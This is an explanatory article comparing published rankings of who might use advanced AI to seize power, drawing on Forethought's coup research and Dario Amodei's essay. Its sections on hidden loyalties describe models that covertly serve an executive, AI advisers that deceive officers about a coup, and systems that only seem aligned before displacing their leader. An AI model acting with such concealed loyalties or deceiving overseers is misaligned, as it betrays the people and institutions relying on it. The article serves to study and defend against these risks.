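# Published rankings of who is most likely to use advanced AI to take power

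## What it means to rank actors by the risk that they use AI to take power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help a person, a company or a government to seize power or entrench power it already holds. Several researchers and company leaders have named different actors as the most likely to use AI this way. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, interviewed in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025), worries most about heads of state and the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list and AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, at the bottom. An interview with Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, by Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections while a small group of oligarchs decides its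 foreign policy and investments. Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety name no actor in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which classes the concentration of power among threats that "no single actor intended".

### Power concentration, and why AI might increase it

Power concentration means a small group gaining large, unchecked power over everyone else. Hadshar defines it in much the same words in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post announcing her 80,000 Hours article. The article, *Extreme power concentration*, sets a high bar, which is that a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would not meet that standard by itself, because even the strongest government doesn't make all of those decisions today. No country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's output, and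 no company for as much as 1%. Seizing one government could be a step towards power concentration, or the last step if power had already gathered in a few hands. Overthrowing a government is a smaller event than coming to rule everyone, so rankings of who might do each need not match.

People give two arguments for thinking that AI raises the risk. The first is that rulers need other people, whom AI could replace. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, even a dictator depends on supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, and who can desert him. Davidson gave Filan the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power and then, facing discontent across society, handed it back to a more democratic government. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, which makes it very hard for a president to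 enlist them in a coup. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle, because machines would obey whoever set their instructions. Davidson thinks current US law might permit military robots that just follow the commander-in-chief. The argument also applies to civilian work. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Today, anyone attempting something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable.

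The other argument is that if AI systems can do AI research, the first developer to automate that research might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability that AI systems themselves cause, and pull far ahead of its competitors. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy model of how a small economic lead could grow. Suppose growth is faster than exponential, so that the size of an economy at time t is E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1. Economy A is on the same curve as economy B but has a head start of c. A's size divided by B's is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n), which rises over time. With n = 2 and c = 1, A is about 20 times larger than B at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at e^c, so the result depends on the assumption that n is greater than 1.

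Hadshar gives reasons why none of this may happen. The intelligence explosion might never come, or might fizzle out and let those behind catch up. Commercial competition might give everyone access to good models. People who want power might also not trust AI with a coup, fearing that it is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. A small or brief lead in AI weakens the case for fearing an AI company far more than the case for fearing a president. In Davidson's basic story, a head of state needs only the political strength to insist that the army's machines take orders from him, not superior AI.

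### Likelihood, severity and restraint

A ranking of actors by risk may be based on how likely each actor is to try to take power and succeed, how bad its success would be, or whether policy can still restrain it. An actor at the top of one such ranking can be near the bottom of another.

Davidson's remarks to Filan about China, Russia and the United States suggest that the order depends on whether actors are ranked by likelihood, severity or the scope for restraint. He thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic face a very large risk of an executive coup, a seizure of power by someone already at the head of government, because their leaders have completed half or more of the steps. The United States seems to rank higher on severity. He calls a coup there "very, very bad" because it would destroy working checks and balances, whereas past coups have often replaced governments that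 were poor to begin with, and a coup in China might only cement the existing system. The United States also ranks first on the scope for restraint, since Davidson finds it "a bit hopeless" to think about how to prevent a coup in autocracies. He does not want one country to meddle deeply in another's affairs, and his main alternative is to alert whichever people in those societies still have some power. He does not set out three separate rankings, but his remarks could support naming either the autocracies or the United States as the biggest danger.

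Severity also depends on what one counts. A coup in a healthy democracy is worse if severity means loss from the present state of things, but the result could be different if it means danger to other countries. Davidson told Filan that it depends on what one cares about. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* has run into the same problem. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic and that what matters about a foreign power is whether it is aggressive. Amodei argues that a country whose military alone controlled very powerful AI could outwit every other country, much as humans would outwit mice, but this doesn't settle whether the country would want to attack others. He also says his list is ordered by severity, yet he supports the top place partly with reasons about likelihood, such as China's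 chance of overtaking the United States in AI.

Authors who agree about which actors are dangerous can also disagree about how to restrain them. Amodei thinks that refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China may be the most important single measure available. Davidson fears that withholding AI from autocracies would only delay them, because China will eventually build powerful systems of its own and sell access to those systems. Amodei expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China still cannot make frontier chips in quantity, and if he is right, a delay is enough. If the danger lasts for decades, Davidson's fear looks better founded.

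Restraining one actor can also strengthen another. Hadshar's example is government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to grab power and easier for officials to do so. A ranking of which actors to restrain therefore has to include who would gain power if the top-ranked actor were restrained.

### The unit of ranking

The unit of ranking is the kind of actor being ranked, which may be a country, an office, a company or a class of owners. Published rankings often use different units with no mention of the difference. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, the extreme outcome is that almost all global power ends up in a single country, a single company or one person. All three can be true at once, since one person can control a company that dominates a country that dominates the world.

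A fictional scenario by Hadshar shows how much a ranking depends on the unit being ranked. In 2029 an American firm, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into a secret project run by a council of officials and company executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the executives of Apex and one other firm quietly steer nearly every decision through the advice their systems give.

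Who took power in the story depends on whether the analyst ranks countries, companies or offices. Among countries it was the United States, among companies it was Apex and its partner, and among offices it was those of a few chief executives. An analyst who ranked only countries might have spent those six years worrying about China, as most citizens in the story do.

"China", "the president" and "big tech" can't be ranked on one list until someone chooses a common unit. China is a country, the presidency is an office inside another country, and big tech is a loose group of firms, most of them subject to the president's government and some of them suppliers to it. The president might seize power by using a company's AI, or a company might do it by installing systems with hidden loyalties in the president's army. Comparing the three requires a single frame, such as "which officeholder or executive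 inside the United States?" or "which government, treated as a single actor?" Davidson does something like this by comparing a head of government with a company's leaders, and separately comparing the countries in which either might act. Amodei mixes units, since his list includes a party, groups of states and a group of firms.

Even a company may be too broad a unit to rank, because some of its staff could plant a secret loyalty in a model, possibly without the chief executive's knowledge. Davidson and Filan discussed which staff could do this, and Davidson's best guess was the people who carry out the last stages of training, when a model acquires its personality and goals.

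### Explicit and implied rankings

An explicit ranking states an order of actors by likelihood or severity, as Amodei's list does. Davidson comes close to giving one when he compares coups by heads of state with corporate coups, in which the leaders of an AI company seize power. He sees considerations on both sides but thinks the company faces the higher technical hurdle, because it must hide what it is doing while a president can act openly.

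Most authors don't rank actors explicitly, but a reader can infer a ranking from what they recommend, what they emphasise or how their story goes. The most useful rule is to look at what an author recommends, against whom, and whom they trust to carry it out. Amodei gives an explicit list, so the rule can be tested on him. He would deny chips to the CCP, supply AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its allies, and set hard limits on what democratic governments may do to their own citizens. These recommendations put the CCP first, as his list does. They also show, as the order alone does not, that he trusts democracies with strong AI to contain the CCP even though he ranks them directly below it as a danger.

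The rule gives a different picture when applied to Hadshar. Her list of measures includes contracts between AI companies and governments that leave no single actor with too much influence, access to the best systems for Congress and for auditors, datacentres in democracies outside the United States, and better protection for whistleblowers. These measures constrain company executives and the US executive branch. She trusts legislators, auditors, employees and allied democracies. No measure on the list is aimed at China, so one could infer that she ranks American insiders as a greater risk than Beijing.

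That inference may well be wrong, because authors recommend things their readers can do, and readers of an English-language careers site can do more about American companies than about the CCP. Davidson is the clearest example of the problem. Somebody who shared his views might devote every recommendation to the United States because the autocratic cases seem hopeless, and anyone applying the rule would then conclude that China and Russia worried that person least.

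Authors may also choose not to say who they think is most likely to take power. Hadshar warns that publicity about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and she advises less adversarial language. A scenario is even weaker evidence of its author's ranking, because its villain is only someone the author finds plausible. Hadshar says that the companies and institutions in her scenario are made up, that she has no real actors in mind, and that events could go many other ways.

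Similar care is needed when an author names nobody. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause, and they put power concentration among systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI fits into society and for which many actors share responsibility. But they also have a category for deliberate misuse by nation states, corporations and individuals, which would include a president who used AI to stage a coup. So when they classify power concentration as systemic, they are describing one way that power might gather, by drift, and not denying that someone might seize it.

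### The risk factors that recur

A risk factor is a feature of an actor or its situation that an author says makes a seizure of power more likely or worse. Seven come up repeatedly. One is control of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, which AI companies have by default and a head of state would have to intervene to get. Another is existing coercive power, meaning armies, police and legal authority, which the companies lack. A third is weak checks, meaning courts, legislatures and agencies that cannot or will not stop a leader. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over several decades, and Hungary, where checks have gradually disappeared.

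Amodei considers an actor's record of repression, citing China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs. Another factor is motive, meaning the wish to rule. Davidson thinks that a great many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone, which is partly why he is more concerned about AI-enabled coups than AI-enabled terrorism. Ownership matters because, if AI replaces labour, income will flow to whoever owns capital and land. An actor's place in the world order determines whether a seizure of power at home could spread abroad and whether any other country could resist it.

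Authors differ over whether one factor is enough. Amodei introduces his list with criteria joined by "or": the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. But he puts the CCP at the top because China combines AI ability, autocracy and a surveillance state more than any other country does. In practice he ranks by the combination, though he doesn't give numerical weights that would make this choice visible.

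The seven factors fit under means, motive and opportunity. Control of frontier AI, coercive power and ownership are means. A record of repression is mostly evidence of motive, while weak checks and a dominant place in the world provide opportunity. Ownership fits least well, because wealth may bring its owners power even if they don't seek it. Hadshar describes a future in which AI companies pay the vast majority of a government's revenue, so the government comes to serve them without anyone staging a coup.

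## Ranking by office: heads of state, AI company leaders and military officials

In April 2025 Forethought published the fullest argument for ranking offices rather than countries or firms. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that an AI-enabled coup would most likely come from heads of state, military officials or the leaders of frontier AI projects, which can be companies or government programmes. They don't say which of the three groups is the most dangerous. Their summary mentions AI leaders first and their abstract starts with military and government leaders, but their argument doesn't depend on the order.

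The claim is about AI far stronger than the systems of 2025, able to beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many such systems one company could run as workers by 2030. The biggest company might have the equivalent of 10^8 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 2 × 10^15 operations a second and in use 40% of the time, or roughly 10^23 operations a second in total. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If an AI system needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even a million is several times the number of people who worked on the Manhattan Project.

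Davidson and colleagues ask what someone in a given office could do with an advanced AI workforce. In a footnote, they decline to estimate how many people would want to seize power. They think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting something much more moderate, or believes that holding back would lead to catastrophe. Their list of offices is therefore based on means and opportunity, and takes little account of motive.

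### Systems that openly obey one leader

The first of their three risk factors is "singular loyalty", meaning training or instructions that make a system carry out one person's orders, with nothing in its design to override them.

The path to taking power begins when an institution replaces its staff with AI. Someone then has to decide what the AI does when an order conflicts with the law or with another order. The head of the institution has an obvious claim to the final say, since he already had authority over the staff that AI replaced. Precedent also favors him, because military AI has so far followed instructions and left legal compliance to its human operators. A better rule is hard to write because designers would have to settle how much legal risk a system may take, what it does when a president and a court disagree, and what it does when it lacks the facts to judge an order. Commanders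 may also not trust AI to make these judgements. If designers instead train systems to follow the letter of the law, a leader with good AI advisers could search for a loophole that human officers would never have taken seriously.

Davidson describes an American version in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the August 2025 interview with Filan. Tension with China rises, and the United States rushes to adopt AI in its military. The president says that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Opponents point out that he could use it to stage a coup, but he has supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him, so he gets his way. He then probably uses no more force than he needs. He ignores one check on his power after another, and if people protest, he orders the drones to send them home.

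The same factor works more slowly in civilian government. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers in full and apply them selectively against opponents. Replacing officials with obedient AI systems would be most dangerous in bodies whose job is to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. They also argue that a government that can raise most of its revenue by taxing AI projects has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, similar to the "resource curse" in countries that live off oil or minerals.

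All of this favours the head of state, who is often also the formal head of the armed forces. Senior military officials come next because they too command people whom machines could replace, though under someone else's authority. A company's chief executive can probably demand obedient systems more easily than either, but only inside the company, and that matters mainly for the second factor.

### Hidden loyalties

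An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but covertly serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues, who compare such a system to a human spy, think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI project. They mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as less likely beneficiaries.

The executive's advantage is control over how the systems are built. In 2025, they write, planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult, because the work needed many technical staff and the resulting deception was crude. If AI takes over AI research, fewer people will be able to notice. A hidden loyalty in a company's internal systems could also pass to later systems they help build, including some that armies eventually buy, so military vetting at purchase might come too late.

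It is unclear whether anyone could detect this, and Davidson and colleagues admit that detection methods will also improve. They worry most about one project being so far ahead that outside auditors have only weaker AI to work with.

Heads of state gain little from secrecy, since they can demand obedience openly. A company leader can't, and must keep the scheme secret for years. If somebody kept a copy of the model, a testing method invented five years later could expose the scheme. Military officials are in an even weaker position, because they don't build the systems. Davidson thought the people handling military procurement and its technical side would be better placed than commanders.

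### Exclusive access

The third factor is that a few people could have far more capable AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier projects may shrink, because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the projects for security. Access within each project may also narrow to a handful of people.

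How much a lead matters depends on the pace of progress. Training costs at the frontier were growing about 2.5 times a year, but the computation needed to reach any fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year. Less wealthy developers could therefore often match a frontier model one or two years later, which is reassuring only as long as a year's delay means a small gap in capability. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three years did at the recent rate. A four-month lead would then resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Without that speed-up, a lead would matter much less.

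Safety rules inside an AI project may make a takeover by its leaders more likely. A company that builds a system with superhuman hacking ability has good reason to keep it from the public and from most of its own employees. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows him down. Automation also removes researchers, who would otherwise need access to the best models to do their jobs. Company leaders therefore have exclusive access more or less by default, while heads of state and military leaders would have to demand it on national-security grounds.

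A company could gain power over a state without anyone planning it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies keep for internal use, firms may acquire the kind of intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that only states used to have, without any democratic checks. Governments might come to depend on those systems for critical operations, which the study counts as a possible unintentional seizure of power, alongside the deliberate coup.

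When Filan asked whether a president could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson said it was a lot less clear. The most obvious use of superior AI would be to ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, which leads back to the first factor. The alternative is to build a new force quickly and secretly in automated factories, which Davidson concedes relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. It does widen the list of candidates, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that an actor outside the state could build an automated army from scratch.

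The three factors also strengthen one another. A chief executive could use systems that openly obey him to plant hidden loyalties. Those loyalties could in turn give him exclusive access, because the systems would work at full strength only for him. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr Reeves, who runs a merged American AI project and uses all three.

### The factors set against the offices

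Davidson and colleagues match their three factors to routes to a coup but do not score the offices. The table below combines what they write about each office with what Davidson told Filan. The entries for military officials are the least detailed because the sources discuss them least.

| Risk factor | Head of state | Leader of an AI project | Senior military official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that openly obey one leader | Strongest: formal command of the forces, emergency powers, authority over civil servants | Strong inside the project, weak outside it | Strong within a command, but under a superior |
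| Hidden loyalties | Possible but seldom necessary | Strongest: controls how the systems are made | Weak: buys systems and doesn't build them |
| Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities | Must demand it, on grounds of national security | Strongest: has it by default | Must demand it, and depends on the government or the developer |

AI company leaders rank highest in two of the three rows, but that isn't enough to rank them first overall, because the rows are not equally important. Davidson thinks that openly obedient systems in the armed forces could be enough for a coup on their own, whereas exclusive access would probably have to lead to something else first, and hidden loyalties may be infeasible. So a head of state who ranks highest only in the first row may still be the greater danger.

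Military officials lead in no row, although generals have staged most of what people think of as coups. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups and look less robust against executive ones. AI could weaken the protection against military coups, which depends largely on soldiers refusing orders. But an officer who wanted a personally obedient robot army would have to get it past both a head of state and a supplier. Military officials seem to belong on the list mainly because they would command the robots if nobody deliberately chose who should.

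### Why the office counts for more than the person or the country

The argument for ranking by office is mainly that formal authority lets its holder ask for obedient AI systems and call the request legitimate, and that AI reduces the number of other people who have to agree. Someone without an office gains little from either, however ambitious they are, but a coup might become easy even for a cautious person in the right office.

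Even before AI, coups often needed few people. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains this with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side, and plotters seize radio stations to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson suggests that with machines, a plotter might need only 10% to obey if the other 90% have instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

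Davidson and colleagues think character still matters, but they expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came their way, so they infer that removing those chances might prevent most attempts. When Filan suggested that the way to stop executive coups is presumably to elect people who won't carry them out, Davidson instead called for a broad consensus that government AI should follow the law and that military systems should report to many different people. He and his colleagues also recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that AI companies have internal security that holds even against senior executives.

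Ranking people by office arguably gives too little weight to character. Offices change hands, and a risk factor shared by every president does not help identify which president to worry about. Filan remarked that someone who stages a coup is probably more bellicose than most people, and Davidson agreed. But voters and boards judge character badly, especially in advance, while rules can constrain what an office-holder is able to do.

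Nationality is similarly secondary. Davidson and colleagues say their account of the risk applies to democracies and autocracies alike, and that only their remedies are specific to democracies. The country affects how much more power a leader would need to gain and how much damage he could do if he succeeded.

### The 10% estimate

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said 10% if he had to pick a number, and called the figure "very made up". His rough probability that AI systems themselves take over is about the same.

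Davidson then worked through the reasons. He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that chief executives will face few effective checks if the government doesn't take control. He also expects company leaders to want somewhat more influence, and cites Elon Musk, who he says has altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views he likes. He thinks it less likely that an executive would decide on something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work technically. He put these two steps at about 40% each, for a combined probability of about 16%.

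That is higher than 10%, but Davidson wanted only a rough range. The two numbers agree if the "fairly likely" steps have a combined probability of about 0.6, since 0.16 × 0.6 is just under 0.10, though he didn't say so.

While answering, Davidson noted that the total should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch and "maybe you actually just want to add those up". His examples of the two 40% steps describe the company route. If the executive route also had a 10% chance, the sum would be 20%, or 19% if the routes were independent and one allowed for the chance of both. At 16% each, the figures would be 32% and 29%. Davidson gave no separate number for a president, so his estimate doesn't show which office is more dangerous.

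The figure also has no stated time period. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a repost of another interview with Davidson, gives 10% over the next 30 years but names no country. The original page, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, lists estimates for the next 5 and the next 30 years as a topic. "Davidson's 10%" is therefore ambiguous unless the quotation includes which of these questions it answers, and it is one researcher's guess.

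### Greater risk in China and Russia, greater stakes in the United States

Davidson puts the risk of an executive coup higher in China and Russia because their rulers have a head start. This also makes the ranking of offices clearer there, since a head of state with few rivals left is far ahead of any company executive or general. In the United States, the president and the leaders of the AI companies rank closer together because courts, legislators and officers can still refuse the president.

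He nevertheless called the United States the most important case. He mentioned this only briefly, when Filan said that he himself would look at prevention mainly from an American perspective, but the rest of the interview helps explain why. AI might let the leading country dominate all others, and Davidson and colleagues took that country to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later. A coup in the leading country could therefore lead to control of the world.

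Davidson also argued that an American lead in AI would be much less threatening without a coup. Many groups share power in the United States, and some are committed to trade, to democracy or to allies such as Britain. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower its price. A dictator could order them all to charge extortionate rates, and buyers with no other source of powerful AI would pay.

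Davidson described two ways to weigh a coup in a weaker country. On a "hard-nosed" long-term view, what counts is who eventually controls the resources of space, so a small dictatorship would barely matter. On a humanitarian view, the coup is terrible for the people who live there, whatever the country's size. He didn't choose between the two. But if a coup in one country is three times as likely as in another and would do a fifth of the harm, its expected harm is two-fifths lower, and his remark seems to rest on a calculation like this.

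### Would armies deploy such systems?

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them (a command structure that gives one person too much control, hidden loyalties, and hacking) require the state's own forces to have already deployed autonomous systems. The fourth is secretly building a new force. If armies hold back from deploying such systems, most of the military argument fails, leaving the use of AI to help with ordinary coups and the gradual removal of checks on a leader.

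They expect generals to be cautious but to lose the argument. Millions of AI researchers would speed up weapons development, no military would want to fall behind, and warnings about coups would sound speculative next to a foreign threat. A war, or the fear of one, could lead to rushed deployment.

Sceptics in military studies dispute this. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), commercial AI succeeds because institutional conditions favour it, which may not be true in war, and the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have tended to frustrate ambitious automation since the Cold War. This is a serious objection to using robot soldiers in battle but a weaker one to using them in a coup, since holding a few buildings in one's own capital is simpler than fighting a capable enemy. However, armies buy weapons for wars, so they might never buy robots that could help in a coup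 but would fail in battle.

Luisa Rodriguez's guest on an 80,000 Hours episode about AI and war said that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He sees no arms race in spending, and thinks the United States and China are competing over whose military organisation can adopt the technology. That competition could still lead them to move hastily.

American policy moved towards faster military adoption of AI in 2026. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a Secretary of War who calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed" while Congress moves more slowly. ARI wants a law that sets a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. It argues on grounds of military effectiveness that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where current AI is most fragile. The paper supports Davidson and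 colleagues' prediction that leaders will push for speed, but it isn't evidence that machines are about to replace whole units of soldiers, which their scenario requires on at least a modest scale.

### Could a company leader control the hardware?

Arms manufacturers already make everything an army fights with, but Davidson knows of no case in which one used its own weapons to stage a coup. He told Filan that this is because the weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because the state buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and collusion would be unnecessary if one AI project designed the systems for every supplier.

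Even then, Davidson expects serious difficulties. Hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than one general-purpose model, would control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a plotter would need ultimate control over enough of these systems. Contractors would review the designs, and a military already worried about Chinese infiltration would be looking for tampering. Davidson said he doesn't know whether a plotter could manage this. He saw the difficulty as a reason for hope, partly because a plotter might not know in advance whether the plan would succeed.

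Government ownership of military equipment helps the president. Filan asked whether opponents might replace the president's AI with their own, and Davidson replied that they couldn't do so on military robots, because the government controls that infrastructure. That control also blocks a company executive who has no hidden access to the software.

But a company leader may not need to control the hardware directly. Davidson's historical example is the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company arranged for a country's own military to carry out the coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine a modern equivalent in which officers rely on one AI system for advice, and whoever controls it has every copy tell them that the coup already has the army's support. This would take less engineering but depend more on people believing what the AI tells them. Their main remedy is to use AI from several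 independent projects. Davidson suggested having one company's system run a robot while another company's system can shut it down.

### Would fear of misaligned AI deter a plotter?

Filan put an optimistic argument to Davidson. A company that builds an AI with concealed goals learns that AIs can conceal goals, so it should worry that this one is concealing others and will keep any power it wins. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 5% chance of causing disaster should deter him.

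Davidson was not convinced. He thought a system's ability to deceive outsiders, after a large deliberate effort to make it do so, was poor evidence that it wanted to deceive its makers. The company might also have private tests that it trusted. And if it was already content to sell the system widely, planting a loyalty might add little to the risk it had accepted. He did concede that a plotter would want to spread the company's AI through the army faster than its competitors could, so any fear of misalignment that slowed deployment would slow the coup too. He said he hadn't thought of this before.

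Whether the risk of misalignment deters a president from using AI to take power depends on what he believes about the AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that obviously misaligned systems would deter people, but systems that only seem aligned would not. A coup that used seemingly aligned systems could succeed for a while before the AI displaced its leader. Fear of misalignment probably deters company leaders, who see the test results, more than politicians, who may hear only a summary. Solving alignment would remove this deterrent for everyone.

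### Other replies to the coup thesis

Some critics fear outsiders as much as insiders. Even if the few people in charge of an AI company are trustworthy, there are many more hackers outside it, and one who altered a model's training could gain the same power as an insider. Foreign enemies are also a threat, since a cyber-attack on an automated army could give them control of it, as a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong information security for this reason, but they regard insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant threat. That judgement is sound as long as the best hacking tools stay inside the companies.

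Another objection is that leaders might believe the thesis and act badly on it. A head of state who fears a corporate coup has a respectable reason to put his own allies in charge of the AI companies. Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders who don't know who will be able to seize power will agree to protections against anyone doing so. That uncertainty should persuade most leaders, but it gives little reason for restraint to one who thinks he is already winning.

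A third criticism compares coups with a takeover by AI itself. If rule by a dictator would be much less bad, and if a coup would end the reckless race that makes an AI takeover likely, then preventing coups might do harm. The usual reply is that the two risks call for many of the same measures, such as audits and monitoring, and that anyone plotting a coup has to trust AI with enormous power, which makes an AI takeover easier. Much depends on the measure. Davidson told Filan that the clearest conflict is over whether to merge AI development into one project. Some people favour this for safety, but he thinks it would usually raise the risk of a coup. He added that a carefully designed single project could still be better than the present situation, because so little now constrains the companies or the president.

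### What the models of 2026 changed

*AI-Enabled Coups* treats powerful AI hacking as a future capability. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. The partners, which included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

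People who have applied the coup thesis to Mythos tend to revise the hacking route first. They argue that a small group could now disrupt important digital infrastructure with less skill and fewer people, and that well-timed disruption might be enough to take power in a political crisis. The route that Davidson and colleagues describe also requires widely used autonomous weapons that hackers could disable or seize, and Mythos doesn't supply those. Once rivals and open models catch up, people with no office would have the same tools, so the lower skill requirement wouldn't favour any of the three offices in particular.

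The other revision concerns access, and it moves company leaders up the list. Project Glasswing resembles what Davidson and colleagues recommended, which was to share hacking capabilities first with those who secure critical systems. But they also wanted several independent parties to oversee such decisions, and Anthropic chose the partners by its own criteria. The worry is more that a private firm was deciding who could defend themselves than that it chose badly. A government that depends on such decisions has a strong motive to take them over, and anyone planning a coup would have a motive to pressure, recruit or infiltrate the firm that makes them.

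## Ranking by severity: Dario Amodei's four tiers

Amodei ranks the threats by severity in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), whereas Davidson and colleagues list the office-holders they fear in no particular order. He starts from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines a national security adviser who learns that such a country, with 50 million inhabitants, has appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. One of the adviser's worries should be that a dictator or rogue company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else.

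Amodei mostly fears individuals and small groups when he writes about bioterrorism, but he focuses on large actors when he writes about seizing power. He explains the difference in a footnote. If an attack is much easier to carry out than to stop, almost anyone could do it, so the main danger comes from individuals and small groups, who are the most numerous. Taking power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the candidates are those who are already the most powerful or the closest to AI.

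### The list and his reasons

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China stands out for its mix of AI ability, autocracy and surveillance. He considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies it exports surveillance technology to. He also says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it.

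Democracies that are competitive in AI come next. Amodei wants to arm them with AI because he sees no other way to counter autocracies. But because AI tools need few operators, they could let a democratic government get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers in law enforcement. He adds that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

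Amodei ranks non-democratic countries with large datacentres third. They have no companies that produce frontier models, and most are less repressive than China. North Korea is more repressive but has no significant AI industry. Amodei worries that one of these governments could seize a datacentre, often one built by a company from a democracy, and run frontier AI on it for its own ends, even though it couldn't build better models itself.

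Amodei ranks AI companies last, which he calls "somewhat awkward" to discuss as the head of one. They control datacentres, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. His exception is that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

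Summaries of the essay can easily lose the order of the ranking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (26 January 2026) puts the warning about AI companies straight after the one about China, so a reader could think that Amodei ranks the companies second.

### Does the order follow from the criteria?

Amodei joins his three criteria (access to AI, starting political power and a history of repression) with "or" and doesn't weight them. The United States leads in AI, so access alone can't put the CCP first. The CCP must rank first because of its record of repression and because no one in China can stop the government. Amodei doesn't list weak checks as a criterion, but he relies on them when he ranks democracies lower because of their safeguards.

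The table scores each actor from 0 to 3 on each criterion. Amodei gives no scores, so these are only a rough reading of how he describes the actors.

| Actor | Access to AI | Starting political power | History of repression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Democracies competitive in AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Non-democratic countries with large datacentres | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| AI companies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

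The totals reproduce Amodei's order with equal weights, and also if either political power or repression counts double. If access to AI counts double, democracies tie with the CCP at 10, and AI companies, at 7, overtake the non-democratic countries, at 6. Amodei's own beliefs are a reason to weight access heavily, since he thinks a country without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn" by one that had it. He could reply that what matters is access in a few years, when China may have caught up.

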